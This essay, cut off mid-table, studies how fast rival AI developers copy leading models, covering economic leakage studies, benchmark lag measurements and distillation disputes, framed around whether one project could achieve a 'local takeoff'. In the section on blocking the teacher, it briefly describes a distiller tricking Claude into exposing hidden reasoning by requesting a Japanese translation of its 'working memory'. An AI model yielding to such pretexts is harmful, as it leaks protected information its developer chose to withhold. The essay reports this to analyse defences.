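How far one AI project can pull ahead depends heavily on how soon its rivals learn what it knows. Kokotajlo's models assume some rate of leakage, and Davidson thinks a leading country could outgrow the world only if it made a large effort to stop its technology from spreading. Economists have measured leakage in ordinary industries such as chemicals, electronics and steel.

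### How soon rivals find out

In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published data from 100 American firms on how fast technological information reached their rivals. On average, rivals learned of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. Within about a year, they generally knew in detail what a new product or process was and how it worked.

A rival that knows how a product works still has to make it. Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* describes a study of 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms. On average, legal imitation took about 70% as long as the original innovation and cost about 65% as much, counting everything from research to building a plant and starting sales. (Nobody had yet copied 14 of the products, so the innovators estimated the figures for those.) Costs varied widely, and for about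 half the products, imitation cost either less than 40% or more than 90% of what the innovator had spent.

Together, the two studies give a rough idea of how far ahead an innovator stays. Suppose a product takes three years to develop. A rival that hears of the project after 15 months and needs three years of its own finishes 15 months behind. If it instead waits for the details to leak a year after launch, and copies the product in 70% of the original time, it finishes about three years behind. This is consistent with Mansfield's finding that 60% of the successful patented products had imitators within four years.

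Mansfield also reports that industries in which copying is cheap and easy tend to be less dominated by a few firms. The data were limited, but the relationship was fairly close.

### Secrecy and patents

Patents often did little to slow imitators. The firms in Mansfield's sample estimated that a patent typically raised the cost of copying by 11%. The figure was about 30% for drugs, because without a patent a rival could often work out a drug's composition quickly and start making it. For about half the innovations, firms thought patents had delayed imitators by no more than a few months. For two unpatented products, a patent would have made copying easier, because the firm would have had to disclose information it was keeping secret.

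*Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) compared patents with other kinds of protection, using a 1994 survey of 1,478 research laboratories at American manufacturers. The laboratories reported the share of their innovations for which each kind had effectively protected the firm's competitive advantage. The table gives the average answers.

| Protection | New products | New processes |
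|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 51% | 51% |
| Being first | 53% | 38% |
| Patents | 35% | 23% |

Mansfield found no sign in the early 1980s that firms were giving up patents for trade secrets, and most firms patented most of their patentable inventions. This is compatible with firms also relying on secrecy, since a firm can keep a product secret until launch and still patent it.

An AI company's training methods are more like processes than products, because customers can use a model without seeing how the company made it. Secrecy has its clearest advantage over patents in protecting processes. But Mansfield's figures on leaks suggest that a secret can protect a firm's advantage without lasting long.

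### Copying takes research of one's own

For about one in seven of the 48 products, copying cost at least as much as the original development. In many of these cases, long experience with related products had given the innovator know-how that patents do not reveal and outsiders could not easily get.

A firm's "absorptive capacity" is its ability to recognise, understand and apply useful outside knowledge. A firm builds this ability largely by doing its own research. Mansfield described research as a window on what others are doing, and noted that firms and countries that spend more on it tend to adopt other people's inventions sooner. In *Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States*, he found that Japanese firms developed new products and processes faster and more cheaply than American ones, but apparently only when they started from technology from outside the firm. Their advantage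 seems to have been in absorbing ideas rather than in innovation in general.

Followers therefore have to pay for a research staff as well as for the copy itself. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes a similar pattern in AI. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so whatever they learn from the leaders, they still have to do research. Some of those experiments presumably test original ideas, so the figures do not show how much compute copying alone needs.

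Most of the world lacks the absorptive capacity to copy a leading AI project's innovations, but a rival that already has good researchers and enough chips could copy them. One such rival might be enough to prevent a local takeoff.

Even firms that know about a new technique can be slow to use it. Mansfield found that it generally took more than ten years for all the major American firms in coal, steel, railways and brewing to start using a set of important new techniques. Late adopters then switched over faster than early adopters had.

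### Who gains from whose research

A firm's research affects other firms in two opposite ways. They can learn from it, which economists call a technology spillover, but they can also lose customers to the firm's better products. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying technology spillovers and product market rivalry*, were able to separate the two effects because firms with similar technology do not always compete. They measured similarity in technology by the fields where firms held patents, and competition by the markets where firms sold. In data on 705 listed American firms up to 2001, the gains from learning clearly outweighed the lost business. The return to society from research was at least twice the return to the firm that paid for it.

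*Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2019) extended the work to cover 1,985 firms and the years up to 2015. It estimated that additional research returns 58% to society and 14% to the firm that does it. An earlier draft, *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, reported that the ratio of social to private returns had risen from three to four. Spillovers in the 2010s were about as large as in the 1980s.

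In the updated data, when technologically similar firms had done 10% more research, a firm's market value was about 3.1% higher and its productivity about 2.3% higher. When its competitors had done 10% more, its market value was about 0.8% lower and its productivity hardly changed. Leading AI companies have similar technology and compete with each other. If research by similar firms and by competitors both rose by 10%, these figures imply a net gain in a firm's market value of about 2.3%.

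Most of that gain may not be real, because good times in an industry can raise both firms' research and their market values. To separate the two, Lucking and colleagues used changes in tax credits, which alter how much research firms do but are largely unrelated to the state of the industry. The estimated effect of similar firms' research on market value then fell by two thirds, which reduces the net gain to about 0.2%. The effect on productivity did not fall, so a company can apparently learn a lot from a competitor's research without gaining much market value.

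For a local takeoff, the learning matters more than the profit. But these studies cannot show whether leaders or followers learn more, because they measure how similar two firms are, which is the same in both directions.

Either followers or leaders could gain more when innovations leak. A follower has more to learn and can avoid approaches that have already failed for the leader. But Epoch AI points out that leaders also copy followers, especially when followers publish their models, and that the largest companies still read the academic literature. Some shared ideas even favour the leader. The transformer, for instance, saves proportionally more compute in larger training runs, so it most helps the companies that can afford them. Knowledge also spreads more easily between neighbours, which probably gives the leading companies around San Francisco an advantage over everyone else.

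Leaks can also be a form of trade. *Cooperation Between Rivals*, Eric von Hippel's study of American steel companies, describes engineers at competing "minimills" (small mills that make steel from scrap) who informally gave each other technical help and expected help in return. An engineer with nothing to offer would get less from such exchanges, so an AI project that stops sharing what it knows may find that its rivals' engineers stop talking to its own.

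Spillovers are probably too weak to make up for a large shortage of computing power. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and doubts that learning from rivals could offset that gap. A rough calculation supports this doubt. If the relationship that Lucking and colleagues found held far outside the range of their data, a firm with ten times as much related research around it would be only about 70% more productive, measured by sales for a given amount of labour and capital. That measure is a poor proxy for the ability to train AI models. However, a follower does not need to match the leader's compute to limit its lead. Reaching the same level some months later may be enough.

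### How much of the value innovators keep

In a 2004 paper covering the American economy from 1948 to 2001, the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept about 2.2% of the benefit of new technology as extra profit. He estimated that they captured about 7% at first, and he judged that this share then shrank by about 20% a year, which would halve it in roughly three years. *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005) added estimates for major industries and again found that innovators kept only a tiny fraction.

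Innovators fare much better in studies of individual innovations. Mansfield and his colleagues found a median yearly return of 56% to society and 25% to the innovator for 17 industrial innovations. Two later studies covered 20 innovations each. One found returns of 70% to society and 36% to the innovator, and the other found 99% and 24%. These figures are hard to compare with Nordhaus's because they measure returns on the money invested in particular commercial projects. Nordhaus counted only profits above a normal return and compared them with the benefits of technological progress in general, including advances that nobody owned.

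An innovator's share can be low even when the technology has not leaked. Suppose a machine saves one customer $60 and another $100, and its maker must charge both the same price. The maker earns most by charging $60, so the second customer keeps $40 even though no rival has learned anything. Most of the loss in Nordhaus's estimate is present from the start, before imitators have had much time to act.

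Nordhaus's result is more directly useful for judging whether a company could grow dominant by selling AI. If its technology created $10 trillion of value and it kept 2.2%, the average Nordhaus found, it would have $220 billion, which is small compared with the roughly $400 trillion of physical capital in Davidson's calculation. A company with a monopoly on advanced AI might keep far more, particularly if it used the AI to run its own businesses. Nordhaus's average is weak evidence about such a company because it comes from an economy in which many firms competed and innovators generally wanted to sell.

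### Faster research and more secretive firms

The wish to sell affects the other measurements too. Selling a product exposes it to rivals, and a project that used its best AI only internally would avoid that. The spillover studies also include only firms that had applied for at least one patent, which leaves out the most secretive ones. The measured rates of leakage are therefore a reasonable starting point for an AI company that sells access to its models, but probably too high for one that withholds them.

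Other differences make AI easier to copy than most products in these studies. A follower in the chemical industry had to build a plant, whereas an AI developer that already has chips can use them for a new method. The convergence of AI designs that Hanson expected also helps the follower. But the follower may still need a new training run, and Epoch AI notes that the leader will keep improving during that run.

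The hardest question is whether leaks would speed up along with research. Suppose AI shortens a three-year project to 3.6 months. If rivals still take 12 to 18 months to hear of it, the project will be long finished by then. If leaks also become ten times faster, rivals will hear of it after five to eight weeks, while it is still under way. Mansfield's data cover work done entirely by people at the ordinary pace, so they cannot show which outcome is more likely or settle Kokotajlo and Davidson's dispute about whether copying would speed up as much as inventing.

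The digital technology boom around the turn of the century is the closest these studies come to testing whether ideas spread more when technology moves quickly. Lucking and colleagues found that the effect of similar firms' research on market value was 48% larger between 1995 and 2004 than in the late 1980s, and then returned to its earlier level. Unusually high share prices during part of that period may explain some of the increase. The effect on productivity, which a stock-market boom should distort less, was only about 10% larger in the late 1990s and had fallen back by the early 2000s. Even at its peak, the boom was far from a tenfold acceleration of research.

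## How far followers trail the leading AI models

Researchers can measure copying times more directly for AI models than Mansfield could for chemicals or machinery, because anyone can give the same tests to every released model. They take a follower's score, look up when a leading model first scored as high, and count the months between the two releases. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and matched o1-preview's scores on several tests, which put it a little over four months behind on those tests.

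This kind of lag measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, not how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. That depends on how fast each of them improves from now on.

### One scale for many tests

According to Epoch AI, the best models tend to all score close to the maximum on a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) within one to three years, so it no longer shows which is better. Epoch therefore combines the results of 41 benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Few models have been tested on every benchmark, but enough have been tested on the same ones to show which benchmarks are harder.

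The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch finds the capability and difficulty values that best fit all the known scores at once. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

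Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2. A model with a capability of 150 scores 50%, and one with a capability of 158 scores 83%. On an easier benchmark, with a difficulty of 140 and the same slope, the two models score 88% and 97%. The gap in capability is the same, but the gap in scores shrinks from 33 percentage points to 9 because both models are near the maximum score on the easier benchmark.

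Since September 2024, the highest ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year, or one point every 26 days. But the scale has no natural unit, so an eight-point lead does not measure how much more research or other work the leading model could do.

### Open-weight and Chinese models

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best models of any kind by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The gap sometimes closed completely, as in mid-2024, when Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model at the time.

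Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed the leading closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points, from January to May 2026. These figures do not fit together well, because the leaders gain 14 points a year and so need almost seven months to gain 8. The mismatch is partly because Epoch counted an open-weight model as having caught up unless the older closed model was significantly better. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the lag rose to six months. Epoch also compared the 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Six or seven months is therefore probably a better summary of the lag than four.

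Epoch AI found a similar lag for Chinese models, which had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The longest gap ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first matched GPT-4. Most leading Chinese models have open weights and the leading American ones are closed, so this comparison largely involves the same models as the one between open and closed models.

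Lags also differ between skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute, tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and several simulated networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best models from four months earlier. On the networks, where an attack takes many steps, it only matched a model almost seven months older. The institute had measured lags of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap seemed to be narrowing. But it warned that this did not show whether open-weight models would soon match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that had made unusually large gains. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly weaker at hacking than the strongest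 closed American models.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released by October 2026, was the best open-weight model on a cybersecurity version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and trailed the closed models by six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. In September, Epoch had found a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly.

### How often first place changes hands

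A project that wants to outgrow everyone else has to leave behind its closest rival, and the closest rival is usually another American company with a closed model. Epoch AI lists every model that had the highest ECI score when it came out. First place changed hands five times between January 2025 and August 2026:

- Google took it from OpenAI in March 2025 and lost it again after 16 days.
- Google took it once more in November 2025 and held it for 23 days.
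- Anthropic took it from OpenAI in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5.

OpenAI led for all but 39 days between September 2024 and June 2026, but it was never far ahead. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, reached a level that OpenAI had reached less than four months earlier. Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, was less than three months behind, and Anthropic took the lead 12 days after that release. In *AI 2027*, by comparison, OpenBrain starts out three to nine months ahead of other companies.

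Which model leads is also uncertain. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7. That gap equals about three weeks of progress, but it is much smaller than the 90% interval around each score, which is about six points wide.

The table shows each company's best model in Epoch's data from 1 September 2026. The lag is the time from the release of the first model with at least the same score to the release of the company's model.

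| Company | Best model | ECI | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | none |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | none |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 4 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 5 |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 5 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 6 |
| DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 155.2 | 6 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 6 |

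Anthropic and OpenAI were some months ahead of everyone else, and the other American companies had no clear advantage over the Chinese ones. Google, Meta and xAI are very large or well funded, so money alone evidently does not keep a company at the front. But Google had led only nine months earlier, and its score in the table comes from its smaller Flash series.

Newer models came out soon after Epoch's cut-off. In September 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the same top score of 53 on its index, which runs from 0 to 100. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 48, one point more than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July. GPT-6 Astra scored six points more than GPT-5.6 Sol.

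Anthropic led Meta by five points on this index. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released in June, scored 50, so Meta was still below a level Anthropic had reached about three months earlier.

### Why the estimates disagree

The estimated lag depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. Using the Artificial Analysis index, the blogger yaroslavvb (2026) found in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that the lag had shrunk from almost 10 months for DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, to between 2 and 3.5 months in spring 2026. The next table compares his results for two models, and a similar figure for Kimi K3, with the lags calculated from Epoch's scores.

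| Model | Released | Lag on Artificial Analysis | Lag on the ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 2.2 months | 8.5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 3.4 months | 6.9 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1.2 months | 4.4 months |

Even at the top of its 90% interval on the ECI, DeepSeek V4 Pro would be five months behind, so measurement error does not explain the difference.

Another blogger's post, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), examined why Kimi K3 did so well on the Artificial Analysis index. Tests of AI agents and short coding problems made up 58% of the index, and Kimi K3 is good at both. It matched Claude Fable 5 at writing efficient low-level code for AI chips, a skill useful in AI research. But on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it did worse than a seven-month-old OpenAI model. If recent trends continued,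 Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never on the ECI.

Some observers think the race is already over, possibly because some rankings reward the skills that followers concentrate on. State of AI reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found the gap between American and Chinese models "effectively closed". A ranking that rewards those skills could show almost no gap even if followers were still several months behind in others.

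Followers can also train for the tests. If a benchmark's problems are public, a developer may train on them, by accident or on purpose, or keep adjusting a model until it scores well. One 2026 analysis covered nine public benchmarks and eight private ones, whose problems developers are not supposed to see. For each score threshold, it counted the months from the first closed model that passed to the first open-weight model that did. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. The analysis also found that the gap had grown since January 2025, whereas yaroslavvb found that it had shrunk.

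The lags measured on private benchmarks may be somewhat too high. Testers often use outside companies to host open-weight models so that the problems don't reach the developers, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse. Some of the benchmarks were also not fully private. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, which could have helped a closed model pass thresholds earlier. Even so, Epoch AI thinks its four-month estimate may be too low because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests.

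Test scores leave out cost, too. AISI estimated that a long hacking attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. But scaling01 notes that Kimi K3 needs more reasoning than the American models to reach its answers. A project's total research output depends on how many copies of a model it can run, which depends on its compute as well as the model's running cost.

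### Models that outsiders cannot test

All these comparisons date a model from its release, which may be months after the company's own staff began to use it. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, according to scaling01, who estimates its ECI score at 161. The best released model then had a score of 156. OpenAI released a model at about the level of Mythos Preview on 23 April, two months after Anthropic's staff got access. Counting from that release will make a follower that later reaches 161 appear two months closer to the leader than it is.

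Followers also test their models before releasing them, so the measured lag is off only by the difference between the two delays. If the leader waits four months to release a model and the follower waits one, the true lag is three months longer than the measured one. Scaling01 thinks more thorough safety testing by American companies might add about a month.

The error could be much larger if a leader stopped releasing its best models altogether. Suppose its last public model scores 162 and it keeps improving in secret. A follower at 157 that gains 14 points a year would match the public model in a little over four months. Outsiders would conclude that the follower had caught up, even if the leader had moved further ahead. This is the most serious weakness in the data for the question of local takeoff, because a project trying to pull away would probably keep its best models secret.

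In July 2026, when Kimi K3 seemed to have nearly caught up, Scaling01 guessed that Anthropic and OpenAI had finished much stronger models and were holding them back, partly because of legal uncertainty about releasing models with dangerous abilities. Some weak evidence supports this. Epoch's trend line had reached 165 by the start of September, but no released model had beaten the 162.5 that Claude Fable 5 scored in June. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 then came out within weeks. However, gaps of a few months between records are common, so this one doesn't need an unusual explanation.

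### What a steady lag means when progress speeds up

Epoch AI found that the highest ECI score began to rise 90% faster in about April 2024, around the time that developers turned to reasoning models. When DeepSeek-V2 came out in May 2024, it was 14 months behind but only about 3 ECI points below the best model. In July 2026 Kimi K3 was less than five months behind, about a third of DeepSeek-V2's lag, but its gap in capability was larger, at about 5 points.

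A lead can also be measured by the length of the software tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a task takes a person. Scaling01 reports that this length doubles about every four months for the best models, so a leader seven months ahead can do tasks about 3.4 times as long as its follower can. If the length began to double every month and the lag stayed at seven months, the ratio would be 128. If the lag shrank by the same factor as the doubling time, to less than two months, the ratio would stay at 3.4.

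In Kokotajlo's revised model, a project's lead, measured in time, shrinks when most new ideas are public and stays the same when every project keeps its own ideas secret. The lags since 2023 cannot show which case is closer to reality, because progress only about doubled in speed, estimates disagree on whether the lags have grown or shrunk, and Chinese developers were just starting out when GPT-4 appeared.

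The measured lags also come from a period when people did most of the research. A better model gave its maker only a limited advantage in building the next one, and rivals could study each released model and train on its outputs. Lags are also longer when measured forward, to when followers will match the current leader, than when measured back to when the leaders were at the followers' current level. Scaling01 estimated that Chinese developers would match Mythos Preview about 11 months after its launch in April 2026, with a range of roughly nine to 14 months, although Kimi K3 was only four to five months behind on the backward-looking measure.

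Suppose AI makes research ten times faster once a project's models reach a certain level, and the follower reaches that level six months after the leader. In those six months, the leader makes progress that would have taken five years at the old pace. The follower then speeds up too and stays six months behind, so the lag in months does not show that the leader's advantage has grown from half a year of ordinary progress to five years.

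## Copying a rival's methods and training on its outputs

Chinese and open-weight developers have stayed within months of the leading models, although the leaders have far more compute. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anson Ho considers how a company with a tenth of a rival's compute could keep up. It can invent more efficient methods, rebuild the leader's methods, or train its models on the leader's outputs. Each approach narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. If both companies become twice as efficient, the leader's tenfold advantage in compute is worth as much as before.

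Of the three, only inventing new methods could put a follower ahead. Ho doubts that followers invent faster than leaders, because the best-known advances, including large transformer models and reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI, which had plenty of compute for experiments. He does think a shortage of chips may encourage invention. A failed experiment wastes less when training runs are small, and a company with few chips has more reason to look for ways to use fewer.

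### Rebuilding a method from hints

In late 2020 AlphaFold 2, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, predicted the shapes of proteins much more accurately than any earlier program. A small team of academics knew the outline of its design but not the details of its architecture or training. Within seven months they had built their own program, RoseTTAFold. They published it in July 2021, on the same day that DeepMind published the full details of AlphaFold 2. On a measure where a perfect prediction scores 100%, RoseTTAFold averaged 80% and AlphaFold 2 averaged 90%. By Ho's estimate, RoseTTAFold took about half as much computation to train as AlphaFold 2.

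Academics could imitate AlphaFold 2 because training it took relatively little computation. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 took more than 10,000 times as much, according to Epoch's rough estimates, so only well-funded developers could copy it. Several did so within months of its announcement in September 2024. Ho heard a rumour that Anthropic had reproduced the method in about two weeks. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, which would make its head start longer than the gap between release dates.

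Followers save effort by knowing that something works. Ho calls this the "four minute mile" effect, after Roger Bannister's 1954 running record, which others soon matched. Suppose an approach costs $100 million to try and would be worth $300 million if it worked. A company that gives it a 20% chance expects to earn $60 million, so it does not try. If a rival then succeeds, the company may raise its estimate to 80%, even if the rival reveals nothing about its method. The expected $240 million would more than cover the cost.

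DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, combined imitation with invention. The company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes how DeepSeek first taught a model called R1-Zero to reason by trial and error. The model wrote 16 answers to each question in mathematics, coding or logic, and a simple program checked whether they were correct. Training then made answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely, a method DeepSeek had developed itself. R1-Zero saw no examples of good reasoning during this stage, yet its accuracy on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. To make R1's output easier to read, DeepSeek added a few thousand examples of clear reasoning and some further training.

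According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek spent $294,000 on R1's reasoning stage, on top of about $6 million for the model it was built on. These figures exclude the cost of research before the final runs. Epoch estimates that R1 used about a tenth of o1's training compute, but the figure for o1 is speculative.

DeepSeek published its method and R1's weights, so its rivals could learn from them too. Huan Sun, a computer scientist at Ohio State University, said in September 2025 that almost all of that year's work on training language models by trial and error might have drawn on R1.

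### How distillation works

A developer that wants to distill a rival's model typically takes these steps:

1. It collects a large number of prompts that test the skills it wants to copy.
2. It sends them to the stronger model, the "teacher", and saves the answers, including the reasoning if it can get it.
3. It removes bad answers, for example by checking the solutions to mathematics problems.
4. It trains its own model, the "student", to predict the teacher's answers word by word.

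The student learns quickly because it sees a good solution straight away, whereas R1-Zero could learn to solve a problem only if at least one of its own 16 attempts at it was right.

Strictly, distillation means training the student model on the probabilities that the teacher model assigns to every possible next word, which carry more information than the selected word alone. A company can do this with its own models, but an outside customer usually gets only the text. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites an early example of strict distillation, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of BERT, an early language model from Google, with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute.

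DeepSeek distilled R1 into several sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of models from Alibaba, using about 800,000 examples, or roughly four billion tokens. The table gives the results Ho collected for AIME, MATH (easier competition problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
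| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

(Active parameters are those a model uses for any one token. R1 has many more in total.)

The 7-billion-parameter model did almost as well as R1 on MATH but scored more than 20 percentage points below it on the two harder tests. On GPQA, which is multiple choice with four options, the smallest model scored not far above the 25% expected from guessing. MATH scores alone would therefore greatly overstate how much of R1's ability the small models had acquired.

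The estimated savings vary just as widely. Distillation seemed to reduce the pre-training compute needed for a given score by several times on GPQA and by orders of magnitude on MATH. Ho therefore looked for models that had kept a broad range of abilities. Olmo 3, an open-weight model whose training included some distillation, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini is plausibly several times smaller than GPT-5, yet people comparing their answers preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time. The mini models do worse on some other tests, especially those that need a lot of factual knowledge. He guesses from this patchy evidence that distillation can make a follower's compute several times as effective.

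### The disputes over Claude and R1

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of secretly distilling its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes more than 16 million exchanges, each a prompt and its answer, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It does not sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly got access through resellers.

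DeepSeek allegedly had Claude write out the reasoning behind finished answers and grade answers during trial-and-error training. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

None of the three accused labs had responded publicly or to reporters when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. In January 2025 the press had reported that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later told the reviewers of its paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from those models, though the web pages used to train its base model would have included some AI-generated text. One reviewer, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that he could not be completely sure R1 hadn't copied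 such examples, but that other laboratories' replications suggested the method worked well enough without them.

American security agencies took a much stronger position in September 2026. In a joint advisory on distillation, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies and called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' AI development. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost misleading because it left out the true cost of the distilled data.

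They list the American models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, the model R1 was built on. The list includes Claude 3.7, released in February 2025, and GPT-5, released that August. Neither could have contributed to the R1 that DeepSeek released in January 2025, though either could have contributed to later versions. The list also includes older models such as GPT-4o. If DeepSeek used those for skills other than reasoning, its denial could still be true.

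The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. According to scaling01, Anthropic launched Fable 5 37 days before Moonshot announced Kimi K3. That would have left time to use the data in post-training, but hardly any to use it in pre-training. If the allegation is right, distillation can transfer some of a new model's abilities within weeks.

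The reported campaigns grew during 2026. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), from an American think tank on technology and security, adds 28.8 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba between April and June. In September, according to Dmytro Syzov (2026), in *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek*, Anthropic described nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns, of which 151 million between May and July came from a campaign it attributed to Alibaba. (The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping periods and may count some exchanges twice.)

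These counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the accused companies and uses their conduct to argue for controls on chip exports. The counts are also weak evidence of how much the student models learned. Ho uses a figure of 10,000 tokens per exchange for MiniMax. At that rate, DeepSeek would have obtained only about 1.5 billion tokens from the exchanges reported in February. MiniMax might have obtained 100 billion, which the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought enough to improve a model's post-training meaningfully. SCSP points out that test scores alone cannot show how much of a model's improvement came from distillation and how much from the company's own engineering.

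### Blocking the teacher

Anthropic normally shows customers only a summary of Claude's reasoning, which makes Claude's outputs less useful for training other models. In one workaround Syzov describes, a distiller posed as someone who needed a translation and asked Claude to put its "working memory" into Japanese.

By February Anthropic was working on software to detect distillation and had introduced stricter checks on some types of account. The security agencies also suggested subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers. In October Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gave early evidence that newer methods had reduced data harvesting by 90% to 99%. The methods include tighter limits on access to Claude's reasoning, according to a Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks*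 (2026).

A cut of this size would hurt distillers but might not stop them. MiniMax obtained an estimated 100 billion tokens. With 90% less, it would still have had 10 billion, more than twice the four billion that DeepSeek used to distill R1. With 99% less, it would have had one billion, a quarter of what DeepSeek used. Distillers can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, describes this as harder to prevent than direct attacks. China's government has also warned of countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese AI models.

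### Making up for a tenth of the compute

Ho concludes that distillation probably narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold but does not close it. He thinks inventing and rebuilding methods add little because leaders can do both too. He admits that his evidence is limited and that a large breakthrough could change the result.

One way to test this is to estimate how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing model falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, where Yudkowsky works, compares the first model to reach a given test score with later models that reached it using less training compute. For models from 2023 to 2025, the compute needed fell 16-fold or about 60-fold a year, depending on how the results are averaged. Its final estimate, which also takes other evidence into account, is 20-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to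 200.

The range is wide because a few unusual models can determine the result. The full analysis found yearly reductions from twofold to 30,000-fold, depending on the score. One critic noted that newer models are more likely to have been trained for the tests, and that reasoning models save training compute partly by using more compute when they run. The same critic still forecast a reduction of about 13-fold over the following year for one score. Ho's best guess for software progress is tenfold a year, with a range of twofold to 50-fold.

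Matching a much older model gives a lower rate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) considers nanochat, a small model that cost $73 to train and performs as well as GPT-2, which cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019. The cost fell 600-fold in seven years. Cheaper hardware accounts for about sixfold, leaving 100-fold for everything else, or slightly less than twofold a year. But nanochat is much simpler than a modern reasoning model, so its training may not involve the areas where progress has been fastest.

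If the compute needed for a given result falls by a constant factor each year, then

delay in years = log(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ log(yearly factor)

The table shows the delay before a follower can match the leader's current model, assuming both spend the same share of their compute on training.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Follower has a tenth of the compute | Follower has a quarter |
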